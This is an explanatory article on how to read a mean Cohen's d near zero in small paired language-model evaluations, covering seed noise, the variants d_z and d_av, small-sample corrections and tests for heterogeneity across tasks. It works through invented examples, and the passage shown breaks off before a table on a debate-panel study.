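# Interpreting a mean Cohen's d near zero in small paired evaluations of language models

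## What the summary reports, with an example of six tasks and five seeds

Cohen's d expresses the difference between two averages in standard deviations rather than in the original units. It is one of the most common effect sizes in psychology, and it appeals to language model researchers because it makes tests with different scales comparable. A paper that compares two methods on a few tests can average the results and report them in one line, such as "mean d 0.05, standard deviation 0.60, method A ahead on three of six tasks". The mean is close to zero, the standard deviation is twelve times as large, and the wins split evenly. These results seem to support several conclusions, some of them incompatible, and the line alone is not enough to determine which is right.

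### How a small paired evaluation is built

In a paired evaluation, researchers run two methods, A and B, on the same tasks. A method can be a way of training a model, a prompt, or a rule for choosing the next word of the output. A task here is a whole benchmark or test environment, and its items are the individual questions or problems in it. GSM8K, for example, is a task made up of grade-school math word problems. A metric turns the responses into numbers. The most common metric is exact matching, which counts an answer as right only if it agrees with the reference answer. In *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) reviewed 445 papers that introduced language-model benchmarks and found that 81.3% used exact matching at least in part.

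The same model can score differently on the same task between runs. *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars* lists several causes, including random sampling of the output, hardware that does not repeat calculations exactly, changing test environments and the grading procedure. If a method involves training, the order of the training data and the model's starting values also cause variation. Researchers therefore repeat the comparison with several seeds, which are the numbers used to start the random-number generator.

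Each graded response in such a design is labeled by method, task, seed and item. *Contrastive Decoding for Synthetic Data Generation in Low-Resource Language Modeling* (2025) averages its results first over the items of a task and then over seeds, with the same items for every method. Two methods, A and B, tested on six tasks with five seeds and 200 items per task, would produce 12,000 graded responses. Averaging over items leaves 60 scores. Subtracting B's score from A's on the same task and seed leaves 30 paired differences. Averaging those over seeds leaves six, and averaging over tasks leaves one.

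### Why so few runs

Many research teams cannot afford five seeds. *Unifying Local Communications and Local Updates for LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports single training runs because repeating them with new seeds is "often prohibitively expensive". Testing has become expensive too, especially for agents, which are models that carry out long chains of actions. According to Hugging Face's *AI evals are becoming the new compute bottleneck* (2026), the Holistic Agent Leaderboard spent about $40,000 to run nine models on nine benchmarks with one seed each, and eight runs of everything would have cost about $320,000. On PaperBench, where an agent has to replicate machine-learning papers from scratch, comparing six models with three seeds costs more than $150,000.

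The number of items is often small as well. In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) say that small, highly specialised benchmarks are increasingly common, and show that the usual formulas give much too narrow error bars on them.

Cost does not explain why so many papers omit error bars. Of the benchmark papers that Bean and colleagues reviewed, 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Those papers date from 2018 to 2024, so the figure mostly describes practice before *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), an early call to report standard errors and to compare two models using their differences on each question. Miller put existing statistical tools into a form that people who evaluate language models could use directly. Knopov and Shvai (2026), in *Equivalence testing and run-count design for stochastic machine-learning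 experiments*, trace the study of tests for comparing learning algorithms back to 1998.

Miller's opening example compares two fictional models on three benchmarks. "Dreadnought" leads by 3.1 points on a coding benchmark and by 2.7 on a multilingual mathematics benchmark, while "Galleon" leads by 2.5 points on another mathematics benchmark. When Miller computes the paired standard errors, only Galleon's lead is distinguishable from noise.

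*Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) later extended the approach from two models to any number. Across six models and 1,497 shared questions, five of the fifteen pairwise differences were significant by the usual test, and three remained significant after a correction for the number of comparisons. The US standards agency NIST then published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a report on statistical models that split the variation in benchmark scores into its sources.

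Miller's error bars cover random variation in which questions a benchmark contains and which answers the model samples, but not variation from training the model again. Knopov and Shvai separate item noise from seed noise because a larger test set reduces the former, while only more runs reduce the latter.

### The quantities, worked out on one task

On one invented task, the paired differences in accuracy across five seeds are +2.8, −1.2, +3.8, +0.8 and +2.8 percentage points. Method A does better with four seeds and worse with one.

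The mean is the sum divided by the count, here 9.0 / 5 = 1.8 points.

The standard deviation describes how far the individual differences typically lie from that mean. Their distances from 1.8 are 1, −3, 2, −1 and 1. Squaring these distances, so that negatives and positives do not cancel, and adding the squares gives 16. Dividing 16 by 4, one less than the number of differences, gives 4, and the square root is 2 points.

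The standard error describes how far the mean would typically move if someone repeated the whole study with five new seeds. It equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of seeds, which here is 2 / √5, or about 0.9 points. With twenty seeds, the standard deviation would stay near 2, because individual runs would vary as much as before, but the standard error would fall to about 0.45. Papers often print a "±" after a score, and readers have to check which of the two it means. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025), which reports on two methods trained with three seeds each, states that its error bars are standard deviations. One of its scores is 0.1887 ± 0.0057, which would be 0.1887 ± 0.0033 if it used the standard error.

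Cohen's d is a difference between means divided by a standard deviation. Lakens (2013), in *Calculating and reporting effect sizes to facilitate cumulative science*, treats it as a family of measures, since the standard deviation can be chosen in more than one way. For paired data, a common choice is d_z, the mean paired difference divided by the standard deviation of the paired differences. On the invented task, d_z is 1.8 / 2 = 0.90. *A case against default effect sizes in sport and exercise science* describes d_z as a signal-to-noise measure, the average change relative to how much the change varies. Multiplying d_z by the square root of the number of pairs gives the t statistic of a paired t-test, the standard test for a mean difference. Here t is about 2.0. More seeds tend to increase t when there is a real difference, whereas d_z should settle around a fixed value.

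Pairing affects the standard deviation in this calculation. The variance (the standard deviation squared) of the differences equals the sum of the two methods' variances minus twice their covariance, which measures how much the two methods' scores rise and fall together. If a seed lowers both scores, subtracting one from the other cancels the drop they share. Sharma (2025), in *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?*, compared two learned tax policies in a simulated economy over 22 shared seeds and found correlations between 0.68 and 0.99, so pairing removed much of the noise. Pairing would not have helped if the scores had been uncorrelated, and it would have made the estimate less precise if the correlation had been negative.

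Two language-model runs that share a seed may be less closely matched than two simulator runs that do. In *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* (2026), the seed can affect which training examples are chosen, the starting prompt and the training order, but the software does not guarantee that the same seed reproduces the same run.

### Six tasks and one summary line

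The task above is Task 1 in the table below. All figures are invented. Each row uses five seeds, and a positive difference means method A scored higher.

| Task | Mean paired difference (points) | Standard deviation of the paired differences (points) | d_z | Higher mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.8 | 2 | +0.90 | A |
| 2 | +1.1 | 2 | +0.55 | A |
| 3 | +0.2 | 2 | +0.10 | A |
| 4 | −0.6 | 4 | −0.15 | B |
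| 5 | −2.0 | 5 | −0.40 | B |
| 6 | −4.2 | 6 | −0.70 | B |

The six values of d_z add up to 0.30, so their mean is 0.05. Their squared distances from 0.05 add up to 1.78; dividing by five and taking the square root gives a standard deviation of 0.60. The win count is the number of tasks on which A has the higher mean score by any margin, here three of six. A second metric, such as the share of answers in the required format, would have its own table of the same shape and its own summary line, and its mean d_z could have the opposite sign.

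The example now includes two different standard deviations. The 2 points in the first row is the standard deviation across seeds within one task, and the 0.60, which is in units of d, is the standard deviation across tasks after averaging over seeds.

By convention, a Cohen's d of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. The mean of 0.05 is less than small, but only Tasks 3 and 4 have effects below 0.2 in either direction. Task 1 has a large effect in favour of A, and Task 6 has an effect between medium and large in favour of B. Lakens calls the conventional values arbitrary and warns against using them rigidly, because an intervention with a d of 0.1 could matter a great deal if it reliably reduced suicides.

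### Four readings of the line

A reader who sees only the summary line might conclude that there is no effect, that the methods are equivalent, that the better method depends on the task, or that the evaluation is inconclusive. Some of these can be true at once. For example, two methods might be equivalent on average and still differ on particular tasks.

"No effect" literally means that the true difference is exactly zero, which no finite number of runs can show. Authors who report it usually have a significance test that failed to find a difference. Knopov and Shvai point out that such a failure is not evidence of no difference, especially with only two or three runs per method. Before giving "no effect" any weight, a reader needs to know how large an effect the evaluation could have detected. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), a study of models that reason in Greek, had three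 runs and estimates that it would have needed about 11 seeds per method to detect its largest effect, 6.3 percentage points, and about 40 to detect an effect of 3.2 points. Halving the effect roughly quadruples the number of seeds needed, so a null result from three runs would have provided very little evidence about differences of a few points.

Equivalence is a stronger claim than a failure to find a difference, though papers often use "on par" to treat the second as the first. It requires a margin, fixed before the experiment, below which a difference would not matter, and data precise enough to rule out anything larger. Knopov and Shvai illustrate the difficulty with two training methods whose scores differed by less than 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1, within the margin of 0.01. With two runs per method, the chance of certifying equivalence was still only about 3%. Even if the methods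 were truly identical, an 80% chance would have required about twelve runs per method. The invented summary line gives no margin, and its standard deviation is not a substitute for one; *Low-Rank Prompt Learning for Vision-Language Models with Fixed-Token Bases* cautions that its own reported standard deviations "do not establish statistical equivalence". A claim of equivalence should also specify whether it concerns the average over tasks or each task separately.

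Each d_z in the table rests on five differences, so some scatter would appear even if the true effect were the same on every task. Method A is ahead at the top of the table and B at the bottom, which seems to suggest that the effect depends on the task, but that conclusion requires more variation between tasks than the seeds alone would produce. It would be much stronger if fresh seeds put the tasks in the same order, or if there were a reason, stated in advance, why method A should help on Tasks 1 and 2 and hurt on Task 6.

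Calling the result "inconclusive" is a claim about the data, and it needs support. It means that the data are compatible both with differences large enough to matter and with differences too small to matter, or with a meaningful advantage for either method. Supporting it requires an interval around the mean effect and a decision about how large a difference would matter. If the interval were narrow and lay well within the range of differences too small to matter, the evaluation would have answered the question about the average, even with a mean near zero.

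## Find out which Cohen's d was averaged

A reader cannot interpret a mean d of 0.05 without knowing which standard deviation the researchers divided by, and papers often omit this. In *Five different “Cohen’s d” statistics for within-subject designs*, Westfall calculated d in five ways for a simulated experiment in which 25 people gave 50 responses under each of two conditions. The same difference in means gave values of 0.25, 0.26, 0.84, 1.35 and 1.91, and researchers would call any of them "Cohen's d". Westfall usually cannot tell which one a paper used without trying to reproduce the value from the paper's other statistics, which is often impossible.

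### The formulas, and the role of correlation

Let M_A and M_B be the two methods' mean scores on a task, and SD_A and SD_B the standard deviations of their scores across seeds. The classical d divides by a pooled standard deviation, which combines the variances of the two methods. With the same number of seeds for each method, it is

d = (M_A − M_B) / √((SD_A² + SD_B²) / 2)

The variant d_av uses the plain average of the two standard deviations:

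d_av = (M_A − M_B) / ((SD_A + SD_B) / 2)

The pooled standard deviation and the average of the two standard deviations usually give similar results. With standard deviations of 2 and 4 points, the pooled value is 3.16 and the average is 3. *Mean Differences*, a chapter of an online guide to effect sizes, uses the name d_av for the pooled formula.

The third variant, d_z, uses the standard deviation of the paired differences:

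d_z = (M_A − M_B) / SD_diff

The numerator is the same every time, because the mean of the paired differences equals the difference between the means. Only the standardiser changes. With r for the correlation between the paired scores, Lakens writes the variance of the differences as

SD_diff² = SD_A² + SD_B² − 2 × r × SD_A × SD_B

If both methods have the same standard deviation s, the right-hand side becomes 2s² − 2rs², or 2s²(1 − r). Taking the square root gives SD_diff = s√(2(1 − r)). Since d_av is the mean difference divided by s,

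d_z = d_av / √(2(1 − r))

Suppose d_av is 0.2. If the scores are uncorrelated (r = 0), d_z is 0.2 / 1.41, or 0.14. With r = 0.5, d_z is also 0.2. With r = 0.9, it is 0.2 / 0.447, or 0.45, and with r = 0.99 it is 1.41. The difference between the methods' mean scores and the spread of their scores across seeds are the same in all four cases. *Mean Differences* shows the same effect in simulated data, where raising the correlation from 0.05 to 0.95 increased d_z from 0.31 to 1.24 but left d_av at 0.43.

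Statisticians disagree about whether this is a fault in d_z. Lakens cites the argument that d_z overstates an effect because correlation makes the effect easier to detect, not larger. He considers d_z defensible for some questions but generally recommends d_av or a similar measure that corrects for the correlation. Westfall prefers the classical d because it does not depend on the design of the study, and asks researchers who use another variant to "please do not call it Cohen's d". In a comparison of language models, d_z is a useful measure of how consistently one method beats the other across seeds, but a poor measure of the size of the difference between them.

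If a paper reports a paired t statistic, the reader can check whether the reported d is d_z by dividing t by √n, where n is the number of pairs. Some researchers instead use the conversion for two independent groups, t × √(2/n), which makes the result too large by a factor of 1.41. Westfall's 1.91 comes from this conversion. On Task 1 of the invented table, it would turn a d_z of 0.90 into 1.27.

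### When sharing seeds makes scores correlate

Pairing runs that shared a seed gave much narrower confidence intervals in Sharma's simulated economy. Sharma compared two learned tax policies, only one of which let the government pay a universal basic income. In the experiment that rewarded both higher GDP and lower inequality, the basic income lowered the Gini coefficient of wealth, a measure of inequality, by 0.039. The 95% interval for this change ran from −0.052 to −0.027 when Sharma paired the runs by seed, and from −0.097 to 0.018 when the calculation treated them as independent. For GDP per person, the paired interval was about a tenth as wide as the independent one.

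Sharma proposes that the seed largely determined which of a few fiscal regimes the training settled into. Different seeds could lead to very different economies, whereas adding a basic income under the same seed changed the economy only a little. In the same experiment, the typical gap in GDP between paired runs was about 6% of the variation across seeds.

The correlation also depended on the metric. When the government was trying only to raise GDP, the correlation was 0.92 for GDP and 0.68 for wealth inequality. With equal standard deviations, a d_av of 0.2 would correspond to a d_z of 0.49 for GDP and 0.25 for wealth inequality. A mean d_z over tasks or metrics with different correlations therefore depends partly on those correlations.

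Language models can also share randomness if researchers control how the models sample their output. In *Evaluation of Large Language Models via Coupled Token Generation*, Corvelo Benz, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025) gave different models the same random numbers at each token (a word or part of a word). A common sampling method adds random noise to each possible token's score and picks the token with the highest total. If two models assign the same probabilities and receive the same noise, they pick the same token. Sharing the noise does not change how often either model answers correctly, but the models differ by chance less often. On tests of general knowledge, mathematics and coding, the researchers reached the same conclusions with up to 75% fewer samples when the models shared noise.

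The gain depends on the models' scores being positively correlated. Corvelo Benz and colleagues prove that this holds in two simple settings, one of which requires the models to be sufficiently similar. They expect the method to help most reliably with closely related models, such as two fine-tuned versions of the same model. The method also assumes that the models share a token vocabulary. Sharma adds that pairing may achieve little if two methods use the seed to control different random processes, or if much of the randomness comes from sources the seed does not control.

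Evaluations often set the temperature, which controls how random the sampling is, to 0. The model then uses greedy decoding, always choosing the most probable token, so there is no sampling noise to share. *Cord* (2026), which reuses random numbers to compare settings of a decoding method, points out that shared and independent randomness give identical results in this case.

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, tested models at temperature 0 on puzzles that require tracking a long sequence of moves. They ran each test three times with different seed numbers, but explain that the seeds served only as labels. The runs varied because the hardware and servers do not repeat calculations exactly. Llama-3.1-8B scored 16.8%, 18.6% and 19.8%, and Qwen-2.5-7B scored 15.8%, 17.2% and 18.6%.

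Llama's average lead is 1.2 points, and d_av is 0.82. Pairing the runs by seed number gives differences of 1.0, 1.4 and 1.2 points, with a standard deviation of only 0.2, so d_z is 6.0. The scores of all four models the researchers ran on their own hardware rose from the first run to the third. Something may have changed between runs that affected every model, but it was not the seed, and three runs are too few to establish a correlation.

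### Why the labels do not carry over

Cohen's labels were meant for the classical d, which in psychology usually compares a difference with the natural variation among people. When d is computed across seeds, the difference is divided by the variation of one system over repeated runs. There is no reason why half a standard deviation should count as "medium" in both cases. The labels are even less suitable for d_z. When r is 0.9, a difference with a d_av of 0.2 is "small" by d_av but nearly "medium" by d_z.

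Guo and colleagues also tried encouraging models to reason for longer. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 28.3% to 29.1%, with standard deviations across runs of 1.8 and 1.7 points. Dividing the 0.8-point rise by the pooled standard deviation gives a d of 0.46, close to "medium", although Guo and colleagues describe the encouragement as ineffective.

The same 0.8 points would give a d of only 0.02 if the standardiser came from individual items, because an item scored as right or wrong has a standard deviation of about 0.45 when the model gets 28% of items right. Westfall's values of 0.25 and 0.84 differ for a similar reason. The smaller one uses the variation among individual responses, while the larger one first averages each person's 50 responses, which removes much of the noise. Averaging over more responses tends to increase the larger value even if the underlying effect stays the same. A reader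 therefore needs to know both the formula and whether the standard deviation describes items or whole runs. More generally, Caldwell and Vigotsky (2020) note in *Does One Effect Size Fit All?* that variants differ in the information they convey and in their statistical properties.

Lakens would use Cohen's labels only for findings so new that there is nothing to compare them with. On most language-model benchmarks, a difference can be compared with many other results, such as the gap between two successive models or the gain from a known improvement.

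### The correction for a small number of seeds

With only a few seeds, d is too large on average, because the standard deviation in its denominator is an estimate. Suppose the true difference is 1 point and the true standard deviation is 2, so d should be 0.5. An estimated standard deviation of 1 gives a d of 1.0, and an estimate of 3 gives 0.33. Both estimates are off by 1, but the two values of d average 0.67.

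Hedges' correction multiplies d by a factor that removes this bias. *Mean Differences* gives the usual approximation:

factor = 1 − 3 / (4 × df − 1)

For paired data, the degrees of freedom (df) are the number of pairs minus one. Five pairs have four degrees of freedom, so the factor is 1 − 3/15, or 0.80. The factor is 0.96 with twenty pairs and 0.57 with three. With two pairs it is zero, because d_z then has no well-defined average to correct.

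In the invented table, the correction lowers Task 1's d_z from 0.90 to 0.72. The mean falls from 0.05 to 0.04 and the standard deviation across tasks from 0.60 to 0.48. The order of the tasks and the sign of the mean stay the same because every task has five seeds. If some tasks had three seeds and others twenty, the correction would shrink some tasks' effects much more than others, and the mean could change sign.

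The corrected value is often called Hedges' g, but a value labelled "d" may already include the correction, because the escalc function in metafor, a widely used R package, applies it by default. The factor of 0.80 fits d_z better than the other variants. Cousineau shows that for a pooled standardiser in a paired design, the degrees of freedom depend on the correlation, so with five pairs of uncorrelated scores the factor would be about 0.90. Even after correction, a d from five seeds has a large sampling error.

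### When the standardiser is close to zero

When the standardiser is small, even a trivial difference can give a very large d. Method A leads by 0.2 points on Task 3 of the invented table, where the standard deviation of the paired differences is 2 points and d_z is 0.10. If that standard deviation were 0.05 points, d_z would be 4.0, and the mean over all six tasks would rise from 0.05 to 0.70 even though every method's average score stayed the same. If the difference were the same on every seed, the standard deviation would be zero and d_z would be undefined. Greedy decoding on fully repeatable hardware would make d_z undefined on every task for this reason.

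In a published example, Guo and colleagues gave the models a program that could solve the puzzles exactly. Accuracy rose so much that d, calculated from three runs with the program and three without, was above 30 for every model, although the rounded figures for o3-mini give about 29. For Llama-3.1-8B, accuracy rose from 18.4% to 78.3%, with standard deviations of 1.5 and 1.7 points, which gives a d of about 37. The researchers warn that the magnitude "should not be interpreted as a conventional effect size", because the three runs reflect irregularities in the computing rather than independent samples. The gain of 60 points is large, but halving the standard deviations would have doubled d to about 75 without changing the average accuracies.

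Dwivedi and Soni (2026), in *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, report a d of 10.98. They asked language models to sort 200 news articles into four categories, with zero to eight worked examples in the prompt. For Llama 3.1 8B, two examples raised the macro-F1 score from 0.525 to 0.866. Macro-F1 scores each category on both missed articles and false alarms, then averages the four scores. Dwivedi and Soni attribute the extreme d partly to the large gain and partly to near-zero variance without examples, where they say the model failed very consistently. They advise reading the value as "so large that the normal-distribution model is inapplicable", not as a precise measurement.

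Judging by their other figures, they may instead have divided the gain by the standard error of the F1 score. A gain of 0.341 and a d of 10.98 imply a standardiser of about 0.031, which is close to the standard error of about 0.033 implied by their 95% interval of 0.461 to 0.589. Their formula uses the standard deviation of individual articles' contributions to the score, which should be much larger when a model gets a substantial share of articles wrong. A standard deviation of roughly 0.4 would give a d of about 0.8.

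The result for Gemini Flash Lite supports the same conclusion. Its d of 1.70 is "very large" by the paper's thresholds, yet the significance test gives a p-value of 0.23, meaning that chance could easily produce a gain of that size. With 200 articles, a d of 1.70 based on individual articles would give a p-value near zero. The paper therefore seems to have divided the mean gain by a standard error. If so, its d values would roughly double with four times as many articles, even if the scores stayed the same.

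### How standardising can reverse the sign

The choice of standardiser can determine which method appears better. The table below repeats the invented results and adds the assumption that each method's scores have a standard deviation of 5 points across seeds on every task. The correlations follow from the formula for SD_diff.

| Task | Mean paired difference (points) | Standard deviation of the paired differences (points) | Correlation r | d_z | d_av |
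|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | +1.8 | 2 | 0.92 | +0.90 | +0.36 |
| 2 | +1.1 | 2 | 0.92 | +0.55 | +0.22 |
| 3 | +0.2 | 2 | 0.92 | +0.10 | +0.04 |
| 4 | −0.6 | 4 | 0.68 | −0.15 | −0.12 |
| 5 | −2.0 | 5 | 0.50 | −0.40 | −0.40 |
| 6 | −4.2 | 6 | 0.28 | −0.70 | −0.84 |
| Mean | −0.62 | | | +0.05 | −0.12 |

Method A is slightly ahead on mean d_z, but method B is ahead on mean d_av and on the mean raw difference. All three averages come from the same runs and the same metric.

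The reversal happens because dividing each task's mean difference by its standard deviation weights the tasks unequally. One point of accuracy adds 1/2 to d_z on Tasks 1 to 3 but only 1/6 on Task 6, so a one-point lead on Task 1 counts as much as a three-point lead on Task 6. Tasks 1 to 3, where A is ahead, receive 71% of the total weight instead of the 50% in a simple average. With these weights, the average difference is +0.14 points rather than −0.62.

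Giving noisy results less weight can make sense because they are less reliable, but noise has little to do with how important a task is. Results on long tasks for AI agents may vary a lot between runs, even if those are the tasks users care about most. The weights would also change with a new set of seeds, since each depends on a standard deviation estimated from only five differences. Researchers who want some tasks to count more can choose the weights openly and apply them to the raw differences.

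The reversal shows that the positive sign of "mean d 0.05" carries very little information. It does not show that B is better, because the mean raw difference of −0.62 points is also small compared with the standard deviation of 2.2 points across tasks.

### Standardised or raw differences

The main argument for standardising is that tasks may use different units, such as percentage points for accuracy, seconds for the time to complete a job, or points for the reward in a game. Averaging the raw differences would be meaningless, and changing seconds to milliseconds would change the result. Researchers can also use d_z, a standardised effect size, to calculate how many pairs they need to detect an effect.

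Westfall accepts standardised effects for planning but considers them generally a bad way to summarise data or combine studies, and prefers units that mean something in the field. This argument is strong when every task reports accuracy. A reader can decide whether a gain of two percentage points justifies a more expensive method, whereas a d of 0.4 could be a tenth of a point or ten points. Unlike d, the raw difference also does not change when the hardware becomes more consistent or the seeds more closely matched.

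Tasks with large differences can dominate a raw average. Without Task 6, the mean raw difference in the invented table would be +0.10 points instead of −0.62. A percentage point may also mean different things on different tasks. A one-point gain halves the number of errors when accuracy starts at 98%, but reduces it by only 2% when accuracy starts at 50%.

*Mean Differences* describes an alternative, the log response ratio, which is the natural logarithm of one method's mean divided by the other's. It measures relative differences, so a 10% increase in accuracy and a 10% increase in points scored count equally. Run-to-run noise affects the uncertainty of this ratio but, apart from a small correction, not its size. The ratio works only for positive quantities with a true zero, and it gives an improvement from 2% to 4% far more weight than one from 80% to 82%.

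When all the tasks share a scale, the raw differences for each task are the best place to start, and a paper that averages d should report them alongside the average. When the scales differ, d_av usually describes the size of the difference better than d_z, provided the scores vary enough between runs to give a meaningful standardiser. If they hardly vary, it is better to report each task in its own units and leave out the average.

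## Separate noise between seeds from differences between tasks

A reader needs to know how much scatter five seeds alone would produce before judging how much of the summary line's standard deviation of 0.60 reflects real differences between tasks.

### How much d_z varies when the methods are equal

Suppose two methods are equally good on a task and the paired differences follow a normal distribution. With n seeds, the paired t statistic then follows Student's t distribution with n − 1 degrees of freedom. A t distribution with ν degrees of freedom has a variance of ν / (ν − 2), which here is (n − 1) / (n − 3). Since d_z = t / √n, as Lakens shows, its variance is that of t divided by n:

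Var(d_z) = (n − 1) / (n × (n − 3))

Five seeds give 4 / (5 × 2), or 0.4, and the square root is 0.63.

| Seeds | Standard deviation of d_z with no effect | Range holding 95% of values | Large-sample approximation, 1/√n |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | does not exist | ±8.98 | 0.71 |
| 3 | infinite | ±2.48 | 0.58 |
| 4 | 0.87 | ±1.59 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.63 | ±1.24 | 0.45 |
| 10 | 0.36 | ±0.72 | 0.32 |
| 20 | 0.24 | ±0.47 | 0.22 |

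If methods A and B were equally good on all six invented tasks, the six values of d_z should have a standard deviation of about 0.63, slightly more than the table's 0.60. With five seeds and no effect, about 15% of tasks would have a d_z beyond 0.8 in either direction, and about a third would have one within 0.2 of zero. Six tasks would then include roughly one "large" effect and two that are less than "small", as in the invented table. Seed noise alone could therefore explain both A's lead on Task 1 and B's lead on Task 6.

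The formula does not include the amount of noise on each task, because d_z has already divided by it. This helps because noise can differ greatly between tasks. Zhou, Savova and Wang (2025), in *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds*, fine-tuned an older language model, RoBERTa-large, on 13 tasks with five seeds each. They report variances from 0.07 on a task about duplicate questions to 18.22 on a task about whether one text follows from another. Their formula takes a square root, so these figures may be standard deviations. Even if they are variances, the standard deviation on the noisiest task was 16 times that on the quietest. Judging the spread of raw differences over such tasks requires a standard error for each task, and for d_av the correlation between the paired scores also matters.

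The comparison with 0.63 assumes that noise is independent across tasks. This is often false when researchers train each method five times and test every trained model on all six tasks, because a good training run can raise all six scores together. Shared noise moves the mean across tasks but adds little to the spread. The seeds alone would then produce a spread below 0.63, so an observed 0.60 could include some real variation between tasks.

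### Two or three seeds

With two seeds, d_z can be very large by chance. If the two paired differences are a and b, d_z equals (a + b) / (√2 × |a − b|), so differences of 1.9 and 2.0 points give a d_z of about 28. When there is no true effect, d_z follows a Cauchy distribution, which has heavy tails and no mean or variance. The average of any number of independent Cauchy values has the same distribution as a single value, so averaging over more tasks does not make the result steadier. Half of all such averages lie beyond ±0.71, whether they cover six tasks or six hundred.

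With three seeds, d_z has a finite mean but infinite variance. As more tasks are added, the average d_z converges, but the standard deviation across tasks does not, because an occasional task produces an extreme value. In a paper with three seeds, this standard deviation may mostly reflect one or two tasks whose three differences happened to be close together. The raw differences do not have this problem.

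### Formulas that understate the noise

Many papers and programs use approximations that work only with large samples. *Equivalence and Divergence of Bayesian Log-Odds and Dempster's Combination Rule* (2026), a robotics paper, gives a common one, which sets the variance of a paired d to 1/n + d² / (2(n − 1)). Its intervals differed little from those of an exact method, but the effects it measured were very large. With no effect and five seeds, the approximation gives a variance of 0.2, half the correct value.

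Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau (2018), in *A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals, Part I*, tested formulas for the variance of d by simulation for two independent groups of 3 to 20 observations. Three common approximations understated the variance by about 18% on average. They leave out the factor ν / (ν − 2), which is in the exact formula Hedges derived in 1981. Under this formula, d also becomes noisier as the true effect grows. For five pairs, its standard deviation is 0.63 when the true d_z is 0, 0.65 when it is 0.2, and 0.86 when it is 0.9.

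Software may use either version. *Standardized Mean Differences* (Caldwell, 2025) documents the calculations in TOSTER, an R package. A set of paired differences amounts to a single sample. For a single sample of five observations with a d of zero, one of TOSTER's options gives a variance of 0.4 and the others give 0.2.

Goulet-Pelletier and Cousineau proposed 2(n − 1) degrees of freedom for paired designs, a choice Fitts discusses in *Commentary on "A review of effect sizes and their confidence intervals"*. For d_z with five pairs, using 8 degrees of freedom instead of the correct 4 would lower the expected spread from 0.63 to 0.52.

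### Six tasks leave the spread uncertain

The spread matches what seed noise would produce, but the tasks could still differ, because six values are too few to measure a standard deviation precisely. GraphPad, a maker of statistics software, gives the usual confidence interval, which divides the sum of squared distances from the mean by two values of the chi-squared distribution and takes the square roots. For the invented table, the square roots of 1.78 / 12.83 and 1.78 / 0.83 give an interval for the standard deviation from 0.37 to 1.46.

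The interval extends much further above 0.60 than below it, as usually happens in small samples, because a standard deviation cannot be negative. The interval assumes that the six values are normally distributed, but values of d_z from five seeds have heavier tails, so the real uncertainty is somewhat greater.

Seed noise accounts for a variance of 0.4. Subtracting this from the upper limit of 2.14 leaves a variance of 1.74, or a standard deviation of about 1.3. The true effects could therefore be anything from identical on all six tasks to so varied that A has a very large advantage on some tasks and B has one on others.

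### The random-effects model, Q and tau

Statisticians who combine results from several studies face the same problem, and their usual tool is the random-effects model. For an evaluation with several tasks, it is

observed effect on a task = common mean + task deviation + seed noise

The task deviation is the difference between the true effect on a task and the average true effect. The standard deviation of these deviations is called tau, and this variation is called heterogeneity. If tau is zero, the true effect is the same on every task.

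The model treats the deviations as draws from a single distribution. *Bayesian Complete-Pooling in Cross-Subject Classification for Motor Imagery Electroencephalogram* (2026), which uses the model to combine results from different people's brain recordings, explains that the size of a deviation must not depend on which study it belongs to. This assumption is doubtful in a language-model evaluation if there was reason beforehand to expect method A to help on the three mathematics tasks and hurt on the three coding tasks. It would then be better to analyse the two groups separately.

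Separating the task deviation from the noise requires repeated runs or some other estimate of the noise. *DEPART* (2026), a study of 7 models on about 18 benchmarks in 54 languages, had only one score for each combination of model, benchmark and language. It therefore left out the term for effects specific to a single combination, which "would simply re-label noise". A comparison with one run per method and task can't separate the two either, unless the researchers can estimate the noise from the individual items.

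Cochran's Q tests whether the observed effects vary more than noise would explain. Q is the sum, over all tasks, of the squared distance between the task's effect and the weighted mean effect, divided by the task's noise variance. The weights are the inverses of the noise variances, so tasks with more precise estimates count for more. If the true effect is the same for every task, Q should be close to its degrees of freedom, the number of tasks minus one.

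In the invented table, every task has the same noise variance of 0.4 when there is no effect, so the weighted mean is the ordinary mean. Q is 1.78 / 0.4, or about 4.5, on 5 degrees of freedom. Seed noise alone would produce a higher Q about half the time. Tau can be estimated by subtracting the noise variance from 0.36, the variance of the six effects. The result is slightly negative, so the estimate is set to zero by convention.

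Using the approximate variance of 1/n would double Q to 8.9 and raise the estimate of tau to 0.39. A paper could then report moderate variation between tasks that was entirely due to the wrong formula.

The same test works on raw differences. For the invented table, Q is 7.3 when the differences are in percentage points and each task's standard error is calculated from its own five seeds. The usual chi-squared test gives a p-value of 0.20, and even this overstates the evidence that the tasks differ, because some of the standard errors will be too small by chance.

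A low Q is weak evidence that the tasks are alike. If tau were 0.5, the true effects would often differ by half a standard deviation or more, yet with six tasks and five seeds per task, Q would reach significance only about a quarter of the time. Using twenty seeds per task would raise that to about 85%.

Q also depends on how precise the individual results are, so it does not measure the amount of heterogeneity. *A meta-analysis on the performance of machine-learning based language models* (2025), which combined 20 studies of how accurately models classify the sentiment of a text, reports an estimated average accuracy of 80% and a Q of 518,042. With very precise results, even small differences between studies would give an enormous Q. Tau measures how much the effect varies, in the same units as the effect.

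### A small mean that hides opposite effects

A published comparison of a single model with a debate panel has a summary much like the invented one, but its tasks really do differ. In *More Debate, Same Evidence*, Ji (2026) tested whether several copies of a model judge factual claims better after discussing them. The models had to decide whether a piece of evidence supports a claim. The panel had three GPT-5.5 Chat agents, told to act as a skeptic, an advocate and a subject expert. They judged each claim, read one another's arguments and judged it again. Fixed rules then combined their verdicts.

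The comparison covered six datasets with 1,950 examples in total. The differences and intervals below are Ji's. Each standard error is the width of the interval divided by 3.92, and the last column shows each dataset's contribution to Q.

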